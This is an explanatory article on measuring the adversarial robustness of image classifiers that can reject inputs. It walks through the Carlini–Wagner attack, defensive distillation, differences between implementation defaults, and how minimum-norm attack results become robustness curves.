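# Measuring the adversarial robustness of image classifiers that can reject inputs, and the role of unbounded attacks

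## Adversarial perturbations, norm balls and the option to reject

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. Researchers measure their robustness with attacks, algorithms that search for a change, usually a very small one, that makes the classifier mislabel the picture. Some classifiers can also reject a picture instead of labeling it. This makes robustness harder to measure, because a change that would have produced a wrong label may produce a rejection instead, and the tester has to decide whether a rejection counts as a failure.

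### How a small change fools a classifier

An image classifier receives a picture as a vector x of numbers between 0 and 1. A grey-scale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 entries, one per pixel; a colour picture has three per pixel. A neural network turns x into one score per class, called a logit. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) writes the logits as Z(x). The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "ship" become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier assigns the label "cat". People usually read these numbers as probabilities, or as the network's confidence. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores tie, and crossing it changes the label.

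An adversarial example is an input changed on purpose so that a classifier gives a wrong answer, and the difference between it and the original is the perturbation. The standard example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved each of its input values up or down by .007 and gave the result to GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into the ImageNet classes. On that network's numerical scale, .007 is the size of the smallest bit in an ordinary 8-bit image, and a person cannot see the difference. The label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts. An attack is targeted if it aims at a particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do. An unaltered picture is called natural, or clean.

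The directions of the changes matter far more than their size. Goodfellow and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse, and moved each input value in whichever direction raised the loss. They explained why this works using only a linear score w·x. A perturbation η shifts the score by w·η, and if every entry of η has size ε and the same sign as the matching weight, all the contributions add up. With n inputs and an average weight of magnitude m, the shift is εmn. For 10,000 inputs, weights of magnitude 0.1 and ε = 0.007, the score moves by 7, though no single input moves by more than 0.007. With random signs, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.07. This is why a classifier can be robust to random noise and still fail against an attack.

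### Norms, norm balls and robust accuracy

The literature mostly uses three definitions of a "small" perturbation. Suppose an attack changes the pixels of a four-pixel image by v = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0).

- The ℓ0 norm counts the entries that changed: 2. (Strictly it is not a norm, since doubling a perturbation leaves it the same, but the name has stuck.)
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
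- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change: 0.4.

The vector u = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) is the same size as v under ℓ2, smaller under ℓ∞ and larger under ℓ0. So a claim that one attack needs "less" change than another means little unless it specifies the norm and the pixel scale. One step of an 8-bit image is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 1 on a scale from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three norms perfectly measures how similar two pictures look to a person, but they use them because earlier work did.

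The norm ball of radius ε around x is the set of inputs whose distance from x, under the chosen norm, is at most ε. An ℓ∞ ball is a box, in which every pixel can change by up to ε at once, and an ℓ2 ball is round. In high dimensions, balls of the same radius differ greatly under the two norms. For an image of 784 pixels, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 contains points at an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from x.

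Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier correctly labels every input within ε of the original, with a rejection counted as an error. It can't exceed ordinary accuracy, because the original is itself one of those inputs. Testers can't check every such input one by one, so they mostly rely on attacks. If a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 clean images correctly, and an attack finds an error within ε for 400 of those 950, robust accuracy is at most 55%. It may be lower, because a better attack might find errors for some of the remaining 550. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attack demonstrates an upper bound on robustness, while a lower bound requires a proof, which is much harder to get.

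Testers usually give the attack white-box access, meaning complete knowledge of the network, including its architecture and parameters, so that it can compute gradients exactly. Carlini and Wagner defend this assumption as realistic because an attacker who can only query a classifier can train a substitute network on its outputs and attack the substitute. The resulting adversarial examples often fool the original classifier too.

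### Two different searches

An attack can look for the most harmful input inside a ball whose radius the tester has fixed in advance. That is a bounded attack:

maximise loss(x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the correct label. Or it can look for the nearest input that causes any error at all, which makes it a minimum-norm attack:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ over all x′ that the classifier labels wrongly.

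In both cases x′ must remain a valid picture, with every pixel between 0 and 1.

A classifier of two-pixel images shows how minimum-norm and bounded attacks differ. Suppose it answers "light" if 3x₁ + 4x₂ is more than 3 and "dark" otherwise. The original image, (0.5, 0.5), scores 3.5 and is correctly classified as "light". Under ℓ2, the nearest error is at (0.44, 0.42), at a distance of 0.5 / √(3² + 4²) = 0.1. A minimum-norm attack would return that point, which is exactly on the decision boundary. A bounded attack under ℓ∞ with ε = 0.05 lowers both pixels to 0.45, but the score is still 3.15, so the attack fails. With ε = 0.1, it reaches (0.4, 0.4), where the score is 2.8 and the answer is "dark". The bounded attack uses the full ε and goes well past the boundary because the loss keeps rising beyond it.

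No such formula exists for a deep network, so both searches are done numerically. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method does the bounded search in a single step, x′ = x + ε·sign(gradient of the loss). Later versions take many smaller steps and clip the result back into the ball. In the minimum-norm problem, the constraint "labelled wrongly" is awkward to handle directly. In the first work on adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues instead minimised the sum of c·‖x′ − x‖² and a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong label, repeating the search for different values of c. The Carlini–Wagner attack is a stronger method based on the same idea.

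Minimum-norm attacks are a type of unbounded attack, which has no fixed limit on the distance from the original image. An unbounded attack can nearly always succeed eventually. If necessary, it can change the panda pixel by pixel into a photograph of a gibbon, for which the label "gibbon" is correct. The success rate alone is therefore a poor measure of robustness, and the tester has to look at the distances.

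### The option to reject

The idea that a recogniser should sometimes reject an input is much older than adversarial examples. Chow (1957) looked for the best decision rule for a machine that reads characters, given weights for the different kinds of error, for rejection and for correct recognition. Highleyman (1962) simplified this by giving every misreading the same penalty, a rejection a smaller penalty, and a correct reading no penalty.

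If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of λ, then answering with the most probable class, which has probability p, has an expected loss of 1 − p. The best rule is therefore to reject when 1 − p is greater than λ, which means when p is below 1 − λ. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and λ = 0.2, where the classifier answers if one class has a probability above 0.8 and rejects otherwise. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), derived a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate under the best rule, in which the error rate falls as the rejection rate rises.

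In current notation, a classifier with this option has an extra output, ⊥, besides its ordinary classes. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes such a model as a predictor, which proposes a label, combined with a rejector, which determines whether to accept it. Often nobody knows what value to give λ. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes a common alternative, which is to choose what share of inputs must get an answer and use held-out data to set the threshold accordingly. If the designer accepts a false rejection rate (the share of clean inputs that the classifier rejects) of 5% and has 1,000 held-out clean images, the threshold goes just above the fiftieth-lowest confidence score.

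Researchers who worked on attacks turned to rejection partly because defences kept failing. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports that no defence had yet managed to classify adversarial examples correctly, and that recent work had turned to detecting and rejecting them. Rejection is a weaker requirement because the classifier need not recover the right label, but it can still cause problems. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign. The car may be unable to determine how to react, and a person has to step in.

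Chow's rule does not carry over unchanged to this setting, because it assumes that the classifier knows the true probability of each class, and a softmax output is only an estimate. On MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked one network with ε = .25 and found that it misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%. With an average that high, the threshold of 0.8 from the two-class example would have rejected at most 12% of those answers.

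### Three distances

Even if confidence is a poor guide to which inputs to reject, a deployed classifier cannot instead reject every input that lies more than ε from the original picture x, because it receives only the input x′. In Chen and colleagues' formulas, the classifier f therefore takes only the input it has to label, and the distance between x and x′ appears only in the score. The same x′ may lie 0.05 from one person's handwritten 4 and 0.6 from another person's 9. A rule with ε = 0.1 would have to accept x′ in the first case and reject it in the second, but the classifier would have no information to tell the two cases apart.

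The tester has both the original and perturbed images and can measure the distance between them. Many evaluations use this distance to apply an evaluator's cut-off, which counts an adversarial example only if it lies within ε of the original. The cut-off affects only which examples are counted. An adversarial example at a distance of 1.3ε is excluded, even though the classifier accepted it and classified it wrongly.

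A classifier can estimate two other distances at test time. It can keep the training images, or some summary of them, and compute how far a new input lies from the nearest ones. It can also estimate how far the input is from the decision boundary, for example from the gap between the two highest logits. These correspond roughly to an old division in the rejection literature. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) restates it as novelty rejection, which applies where there was little or no training data, and ambiguity rejection, which applies where the label is uncertain, commonly near the boundary. The terms can be confusing. Hendrickx and colleagues note that "distance rejection" is an established name for novelty rejection alone, but they also cite a classifier that treats being too *far* from the boundary as a sign of novelty and rejects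 such inputs. Here, distance-based rejection means any rule in the classifier that rejects an input according to a distance it can compute at test time.

The two-pixel classifier shows how the three distances come apart. Suppose its nearest training picture is (0.8, 0.5). All distances below are ℓ2.

| Input | From the original | From the nearest training picture | From the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
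| Original (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Minimum-norm adversarial example (0.44, 0.42) | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Bounded adversarial example (0.4, 0.4) | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.04 |

Only the tester can fill in the first of the three distance columns. The second changes slowly: by the triangle inequality, moving a picture by some amount changes its distance from the nearest training picture by at most that amount. If clean test pictures commonly lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.5 from the training data, neither adversarial example stands out. (Many rules measure this distance between the network's internal representations instead of between pixels, and there a small change to the picture can produce a large displacement.)

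The last column depends heavily on the attack. A rule that rejects everything within 0.03 of the boundary accepts the original and the bounded adversarial example but rejects the minimum-norm one. A margin of 0.05 rejects both adversarial examples, but it also rejects every clean picture that close to the boundary. A bounded attack with ε = 0.12 would still get past it by reaching (0.38, 0.38), which is 0.068 beyond the boundary.

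## How the Carlini–Wagner attack works

The Carlini–Wagner attack is a minimum-norm attack, and its best-known version measures distance with the ℓ2 norm. The attacker picks a wrong label t and looks for the nearest valid picture to which the classifier gives that label:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² subject to C(x′) = t and every pixel of x′ between 0 and 1,

where C(x′) is the classifier's label for x′. Squaring the distance makes the gradient simpler and does not change which picture is nearest. If any wrong label will do, the attacker can run the attack once for each label and keep the closest result. Carlini and Wagner regard a direct untargeted search as a faster and often less accurate way of doing the same thing.

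### From a constraint to a sum

Gradient descent cannot use the condition C(x′) = t, because a label stays constant until the picture crosses a decision boundary and then jumps. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the condition with a function f that is zero or negative when the classifier answers t and positive when it does not. They then add f to the distance:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′).

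The constant c sets how much extra distance the attack will accept for a given fall in f. The attack of Szegedy and colleagues already had this general shape, with cross-entropy (the usual training loss, minus the logarithm of a label's softmax probability) in the place of f. Carlini and Wagner's main change was to use a margin between logits instead:

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z(x′)_i − Z(x′)_t , −κ ).

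The inner maximum is the largest logit among the classes other than t. If that logit is 5 and the logit of t is 2, f is 3. The outer maximum stops f from falling once the logit of t exceeds the largest other logit by κ, which Carlini and Wagner set to 0 in their main experiments.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* explains that once f reaches this floor, only the distance is left to minimise. The search then moves the image back towards the original until it meets the boundary again. In the first version of their paper, Carlini and Wagner point out that an untargeted attack on the cross-entropy has no such floor. It can keep lowering its objective by moving further from the original, and it ends with adversarial examples that are very strong but distant.

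### Why the loss uses logits

If a classifier has two classes and the correct class's logit exceeds the wrong one's by d, the softmax gives the wrong class a probability of 1/(1 + eᵈ). When an attacker tries to raise the cross-entropy loss on the correct label, the slope of that loss with respect to d has the same magnitude, which is about 0.0000008 at d = 14 and 0.5 at the decision boundary, where d = 0. Carlini and Wagner measured nearly the same values on real networks, with an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ (about 0.000001) around the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example.

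No single c works at both ends of that path. A c large enough to start changing the picture is about half a million times too large near the boundary, where distance then has almost no effect on the search. When Carlini and Wagner tried constants from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ for a similar loss on the target's softmax probability, the average constant they needed was 10⁶. The margin loss, by contrast, has a slope of 1 in d along the whole path. They also found that the target's logit rises almost linearly along the straight line from a clean picture to its adversarial example. With the margin loss, one value of c can therefore work for the entire search.

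Cross-entropy for the *target* label behaves better in theory, since its slope with respect to d is close to 1 at a clean image that the model classifies confidently. But a program that computes the softmax first, in 32-bit floating point, rounds the target's probability to zero once d exceeds about 100, and the gradient becomes zero or undefined.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on 1,000 random MNIST cases. With a random target, the margin on logits succeeded every time, at a mean distance of 3.47. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, at 4.35. The same margin computed on softmax probabilities succeeded in only 44% of cases. Its mean distance of 3.22 looks better than the others, but the average covers successes only, and those were probably the easier cases. A loss on the logarithm of the softmax probability reached 3.58, close to the winner, presumably because the logarithm undoes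 the softmax's exponential. (These distances are about twice those in the paper's main results for MNIST, perhaps because they are squared, so only their order is informative.)

### Valid pixels and the search over c

The attack still has to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. It does this by searching over a new variable w, from which it computes the picture:

x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1).

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, any value of w gives a valid pixel. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5, w = 1 gives 0.88 and w = 3 gives 0.998. Carlini and Wagner also considered clipping the pixels, either after every step or only inside f. Clipping after every step disturbs optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping only inside f lets a pixel drift far past the limit, where its gradient is zero and the optimiser gets no signal to bring it back. Which of the three methods they used mattered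 much less than which loss they used. With the logit-margin loss, clipping after every step did slightly better than tanh, at 3.41 against 3.47.

Carlini and Wagner used Adam for the descent, an optimiser that adjusts each coordinate's step to the recent size of its gradient. Plain gradient descent and descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took longer. They also restarted the ℓ2 attack from random points near the original image to avoid poor local minima, and report that this cut the mean distance by 12%.

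The constant c sets the weight of f relative to distance. If c is too small, the image does not reach the decision boundary, and if it is too large, the first steps follow the steepest decrease in f regardless of distance. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but found worse solutions. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. The resulting distance was within 5% of the best over all values of c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

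In a slightly modified copy of Carlini's *l2_attack.py* (2016), the attack starts at c = 0.001, runs Adam, and multiplies c by ten after each failure. After the first success, it bisects between the largest c that failed and the smallest that worked. Throughout, it keeps the closest image it has found in which t leads by at least κ.

### The attack on a two-pixel classifier

If the two-pixel classifier from the previous section has a logit of 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3 for "light" and 0 for "dark", the original image (0.5, 0.5) has a margin of 0.5 in favour of "light". The attack should recover the known ℓ2 distance of 0.1 to the boundary.

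The cheapest way to lower the margin is to move straight towards the boundary, and each unit of distance r lowers it by √(3² + 4²) = 5. The attack therefore minimises

r² + c · max(0.5 − 5r, −κ).

While the second term is falling, the derivative is 2r − 5c, which is zero at r = 2.5c. That term stops falling at r = 0.1 + 0.2κ, where "dark" leads by κ. The solution is the smaller of these two distances.

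With κ = 0 and c = 0.02, the attack stops at the point (0.47, 0.46), where r = 0.05 and the label is still "light". At c = 0.04 it reaches the boundary at (0.44, 0.42), which is the exact answer. Any larger c gives the same minimum here. Starting from 0.001 (too small), Carlini's search would try 0.01 (too small), 0.1 and 0.055 (large enough), 0.0325 (too small) and 0.04375 (large enough), closing in on 0.04.

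Raising κ moves the solution past the boundary:

| κ | Smallest c that suffices | Solution | Distance | Softmax probability of "dark" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | (0.44, 0.42) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | (0.38, 0.34) | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.12 | (0.32, 0.26) | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.20 | (0.20, 0.10) | 0.50 | 0.88 |

A higher κ produces a more confident error at a greater distance from the original image. Even an entirely black picture gives "dark" a lead of only 3, so with κ = 4 the attack would report failure. The effect of κ also depends on the scale of the logits, so a value that is hard to reach on one network may be easy on another. For example, multiplying both logits by 100 would leave every label the same, but κ = 1 would then add only 0.002 to the distance instead of 0.2.

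### The ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions

The ℓ0 norm has no useful gradient, so the ℓ0 attack uses the ℓ2 attack to eliminate pixels one at a time. It runs the ℓ2 attack and estimates how much each pixel contributed to the fall in f by multiplying the pixel's change by its gradient. It then fixes the pixel that contributed least at its original value and runs the ℓ2 attack again on the rest, starting from the previous solution. It repeats this until the ℓ2 attack fails, then returns the last set of pixels that succeeded. That set is minimal but not necessarily the smallest possible.

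Gradient descent also struggles with the ℓ∞ norm. If one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499, it reduces the first, the only one that counts, and lets the second grow, then does the reverse, and makes almost no progress. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalise every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x′) + Σᵢ max(|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| − τ, 0).

The threshold τ starts at 1. Each time the attack gets every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and repeats. It stops when it can no longer get every change below τ.

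### The experiments of 2016–17

Carlini and Wagner tested the attacks on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the Inception v3 network classified correctly. They compared their results with several earlier attacks. JSMA is an ℓ0 attack that adds pixels to a set one pair at a time. DeepFool is an untargeted ℓ2 attack that treats the network as linear, steps towards the nearest boundary and repeats. Iterative gradient sign is the fast gradient sign method with many small steps. All the attacks in this table succeeded on every image:

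| Norm and target | Dataset | Carlini–Wagner, mean distance | Best earlier attack, mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, random target | MNIST | 16 pixels | 45 pixels (JSMA) |
| ℓ0, random target | CIFAR-10 | 13 pixels | 58 pixels (JSMA) |
| ℓ2, easiest target | MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 (DeepFool) |
| ℓ2, easiest target | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 (DeepFool) |
| ℓ∞, random target | MNIST | 0.16 | 0.19 (iterative gradient sign) |
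| ℓ∞, random target | CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.014 (iterative gradient sign) |

The Carlini–Wagner attacks' advantage over earlier attacks is large under ℓ0 and ℓ2 and slight under ℓ∞. On ImageNet, the untargeted ℓ2 distances were 0.32 for their attack and 0.91 for DeepFool. But for the easiest target on CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's own results show that iterative gradient sign needed an ℓ∞ distance of 0.0078 and their attack needed 0.0092. This is an exception to their statement that their attacks found closer adversarial examples for every norm and dataset.

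In the first version of the paper, which used different networks, Carlini and Wagner also compare their attack with that of Szegedy and colleagues. They report mean ℓ2 distances of 1.51 for their attack and 3.24 for the older one on MNIST, and 0.31 and 3.13 on CIFAR-10, where the older attack also failed on 17% of the images.

Carlini and Wagner counted any image classified with the target label as a success, however far it was from the original. Their ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks found closer images than earlier attacks did. They typically ran 10 to 100 times slower, but never took more than a few minutes per image. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which proposed a later minimum-norm attack, still treats Carlini–Wagner as the state of the art for small ℓ2 perturbations, but as too slow to use during training.

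### Defensive distillation

The paper's main test case was defensive distillation, a defence by Papernot and colleagues. According to Carlini and Wagner, its designers had found that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

The defender first trains a network with a modified softmax, which divides every logit by a "temperature" T, for example 100. The defender then uses that network's output probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same shape, again at temperature T. The second network runs at temperature 1 when deployed.

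Because training divided the logits by T, the second network learns logits about T times as large. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at T = 100. At a temperature of 1, the softmax turns such large logits into probabilities that a 32-bit number stores as exactly 1 and 0, so the gradients vanish and the attack of Szegedy and colleagues stops. The attack works again if the attacker uses the margin loss or divides the logits by T before the softmax. Researchers call it gradient masking when an attack fails because a defence's gradients are misleading, even though adversarial examples exist.

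The fast gradient sign method still failed after the attacker divided the logits by T, so its failure had a different cause, which Carlini and Wagner could not explain.

Carlini and Wagner's own attacks succeeded on every image under all three norms when run on distilled networks. For random targets, distillation raised the mean ℓ2 distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. They describe this as "almost no value", which slightly understates the effect on CIFAR-10, where the distance rose by about 80%. But 0.60 is less than DeepFool had needed for the easiest target on the undefended network. They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had reported, but the mean distance found by the ℓ2 attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

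In a second experiment, Carlini and Wagner attacked a network without using its gradients. They made the adversarial examples on a separate, ordinary MNIST network, with κ between 0 and 40. When the target was also an ordinary network, the share of examples that fooled it rose steadily with κ and was close to 100% from about κ = 20. Fooling a distilled network at the same rate took κ = 40. Testers can therefore also use κ to make confident adversarial examples on one network and try them on another, because a defence that only hides its gradients has no protection against such examples. In his dissertation, *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses*, Carlini (2018) counts 14 defences broken by optimisation-based attacks of this type.

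### Settings that weaken the attack unnoticed

An attack that fails because of its settings gives the same output as one that fails because the classifier is robust. According to the instructions in Carlini's *nn robust attacks* (2016), the code released with the paper, every setting trades strength against speed, and the defaults in later implementations mostly favor speed. The table compares the ℓ2 defaults in a copy of Carlini's code with those in Baidu's Perceptron robustness benchmark (2019) and the MindArmour toolkit, as listed in MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner*. The paper's column lists the settings used in its comparison of loss functions.

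| Setting | Paper | Carlini's code (copy) | Baidu | MindSpore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search steps for c | 20 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Iterations per step | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Iterations in total | 200,000 | 90,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Learning rate | not given | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| First value of c | not given | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Early stopping | not given | off | checks every tenth of a run | checks every twentieth of a run |

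A thousand iterations are often enough. Carlini and Wagner found that Adam came within 5% of its final result by then in 92% of cases, but they measured this on their own networks, and a defence may slow the search. Pure black and white pixels are particularly difficult because they correspond to an infinite w. Implementations avoid this by shrinking the range by about one part in a million, but such a pixel then starts where the slope of the tanh curve is also about one in a million. Adam's rescaled steps help the pixel move away from this flat part of the curve, but not immediately.

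Early stopping makes this worse. Baidu's code ends a run if the loss has not fallen by at least 0.01% since the last check, so a temporary plateau can end the search.

The starting c and the number of search steps must allow the search to reach a large enough c. Five steps that start at 0.01 and multiply by ten reach at most 100. Suppose the designer of the two-pixel classifier divided its logits by 10,000. The labels and the distance to the nearest error, 0.1, would stay the same, but the attack would now need c = 400. With those five steps, it would report that no adversarial example exists. Nine steps from 0.001 reach 100,000 and would find one.

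Pixel scale has a similar effect. Squared distances are 65,025 times as large on a scale from 0 to 255 as on a scale from 0 to 1, so the original two-pixel classifier requires a c of about 2,600 instead of 0.04. Baidu's code corrects for this by dividing the squared distance by the squared range. Carlini's code doesn't correct for it and is written for pixels from −0.5 to 0.5, a range of width 1.

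Rounding matters most when the perturbation is small. A stored image has only 256 levels per pixel, and any change of less than half a level disappears when the image is saved. The mean untargeted perturbation on ImageNet, 0.32 under ℓ2, would average about a sixth of a level if it were spread evenly over the 268,203 inputs of Inception v3. Carlini and Wagner rounded their images before counting successes, because a test that skips this step overstates the attack's strength. Where rounding undid an attack, they repaired it by changing one pixel at a time, since counting it as a failure would understate what the attack can do.

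If the attack is given softmax probabilities instead of logits, its loss becomes the one that succeeded on only 44% of random targets. Carlini's *l0_attack.py* (2016) stops with an error if the outputs look like probabilities, but the copy of the ℓ2 code has no such check.

Implementations can also behave differently under the same settings. Carlini's ℓ2 code counts a success only if the target leads by κ, whereas Baidu's counts any adversarial example, regardless of κ. On the two-pixel classifier with κ = 1 and c = 0.05, the attack stops with "dark" ahead by 0.125. Carlini's code would count that as a failure and raise c. Baidu's would count it as a success and lower c, so the tester would get an example with much lower confidence than requested.

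Baidu's ℓ∞ version has a more serious fault. It penalises only the largest change, a formulation that Carlini and Wagner tried and abandoned, and it leaves out the sign of that change. If the largest change darkened a pixel, the distance term therefore darkens it further. *attack_cw.py*, an ℓ∞ version built on release 1.9 of the Foolbox library, has the same default numbers as Baidu's code but implements the shrinking threshold correctly.

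Such discrepancies are common. *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks and found programming problems that kept many of them from finding better solutions or from running at all. A follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), scored attacks on optimality, which reflects how closely an attack matches the best results of all the attacks tested. On CIFAR-10, the widely used bounded attack APGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another.

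## From smallest perturbations to a robustness measurement

A minimum-norm attack gives the tester one number per image, the distance from the original at which it found an error. Suppose that an attack on ten test images returns these ℓ2 distances:

0, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90, ∞

The classifier mislabels the unaltered first image, so its distance is 0. The attack found no error for the last image, so its distance counts as infinity. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) follow both conventions in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*.

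Robust accuracy at ε is then the share of images whose distance is greater than ε. At ε = 0 it is 90%, the classifier's ordinary accuracy. It falls to 60% at ε = 0.25, 30% at ε = 0.5 and 10% at ε = 1. Plotting this share against ε gives the robustness–perturbation curve, a step function that drops by 10 percentage points at each distance in the list. Robust accuracy is 50% at the median distance, 0.35.

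One run of a minimum-norm attack therefore gives the whole curve, while a bounded attack gives one point and needs a new run for every other ε. To compare the two kinds, *AttackBench* ran bounded attacks at ten radii per image. It doubled the radius after a failure or halved it after a success until it bracketed the smallest radius that worked, and then narrowed the bracket by bisection.

### Why the curve overstates robustness

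An adversarial example at distance 0.40 shows that the nearest error is at most 0.40 away, so each distance in the list is an upper bound on the true minimum. The measured curve therefore lies on or above the true curve at every ε, and the true value at ε = 0.25 is at most 60%.

A tester can tighten the bound by running more attacks and keeping the smallest distance found for each image. Suppose that this changes the list to

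0, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.60, 0.75, 1.00.

Robust accuracy falls to 50% at ε = 0.25 but stays at 30% at ε = 0.5. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) call the curve of these per-image minima the attack frontier. It is the lowest curve that a given pool of attacks can produce, but still only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

Scionis and colleagues use this one-sidedness to save computation, which they measure in queries, meaning forward and backward passes through the network. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000, they discard the new defence, because more queries can only lower its curve further. The new defence's curve would therefore also be lower if both defences were given the same test with 12,000 queries. Scionis and colleagues also conclude that the discarded defence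 is less robust at every ε. That does not follow, because the established defence's curve is an upper bound too, and a better attack might lower it further.

### The evaluator's cut-off and how it goes wrong

A tester who only wants robust accuracy at one ε can run an unbounded attack and then discard every adversarial example beyond ε. *Evaluating the Evaluators* builds this cut-off into its success rate. With ε = 0.5, seven errors in the original list of ten distances count, and the two at 0.70 and 0.90 are discarded.

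The procedure is sound within limits, but discarding an example does not show that the ball contains no errors. The tester has to assume that the attack would have found a nearer error if there were one, and several common choices make that assumption false.

A positive κ, the Carlini–Wagner setting that makes the attack search for a more confident error, can make the attack overestimate the smallest perturbation. On the two-pixel classifier from the earlier sections, the attack returns a point at distance 0.10 with κ = 0 and at 0.20 with κ = 0.5. A tester with a cut-off of 0.15 would discard the κ = 0.5 result and record the image as robust, although an error exists at 0.10. Pintor and colleagues state that the attack needs κ = 0 to find minimum-norm perturbations.

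The tester can sometimes make such an example count by shrinking the perturbation to length ε and checking the label again. Here that gives (0.41, 0.38), where the score is 2.75 and the label is "dark", so the example counts. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) does this when it uses a minimum-norm attack in a test with a fixed ε. Shrinking works on the two-pixel classifier because the boundary is straight. Near a curved boundary, the shortened perturbation may put the image back in the correct class.

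Mixing norms, for example by running an ℓ2 attack but applying an ℓ∞ limit, causes a different error. For a classifier with a linear score and weights wᵢ, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that shifts the score by s changes each pixel in proportion to its weight, so the largest single change is s·max|wᵢ| / Σwᵢ². The smallest ℓ∞ perturbation changes every pixel by the same amount, s / Σ|wᵢ|. On the two-pixel classifier these values are 0.080 and 0.071, so an ℓ∞ cut-off of 0.075 would wrongly discard the ℓ2 result. The gap can be much larger. If one of 784 pixels has a weight of 10 and the rest have a weight of 1, the ℓ2 attack's largest change is nine times what an ℓ∞ attack would need.

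Averages taken only over successes can also mislead. In the original list, the mean distance over the nine successes is 0.36. A weaker attack that finds the same first six distances and fails on the other four images has a mean of 0.19, so it looks nearly twice as good. The median is 0.35 for both attacks, because counting failures as infinity only changes the median once half the images are failures. The curve does show the difference, since the weaker attack's curve never drops below 40%.

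Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled a robust MNIST network on only 4.63% of images after 90,000 gradient computations per image. A mean distance over those successes would have left out more than 95% of the images. Another attack, ALMA, succeeded on every image with 1,000 computations each, at a median distance of 1.26.

### What later attacks changed

The Carlini–Wagner attack is slow mainly because it needs a fresh run for each value of the constant c it tries. Later attacks removed c in different ways.

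Decoupled direction and norm (DDN), the faster 2019 alternative mentioned earlier, adjusts the radius of the perturbation at every step. It moves the image along the gradient, then rescales the perturbation to the current radius. If the result is an error, DDN shrinks the radius, and otherwise it increases it. The gradient determines only the direction of the perturbation, and a single run replaces the search over c. DDN works only for ℓ2, because rescaling to a fixed length hinders the search under other norms, especially those that favour few changed pixels.

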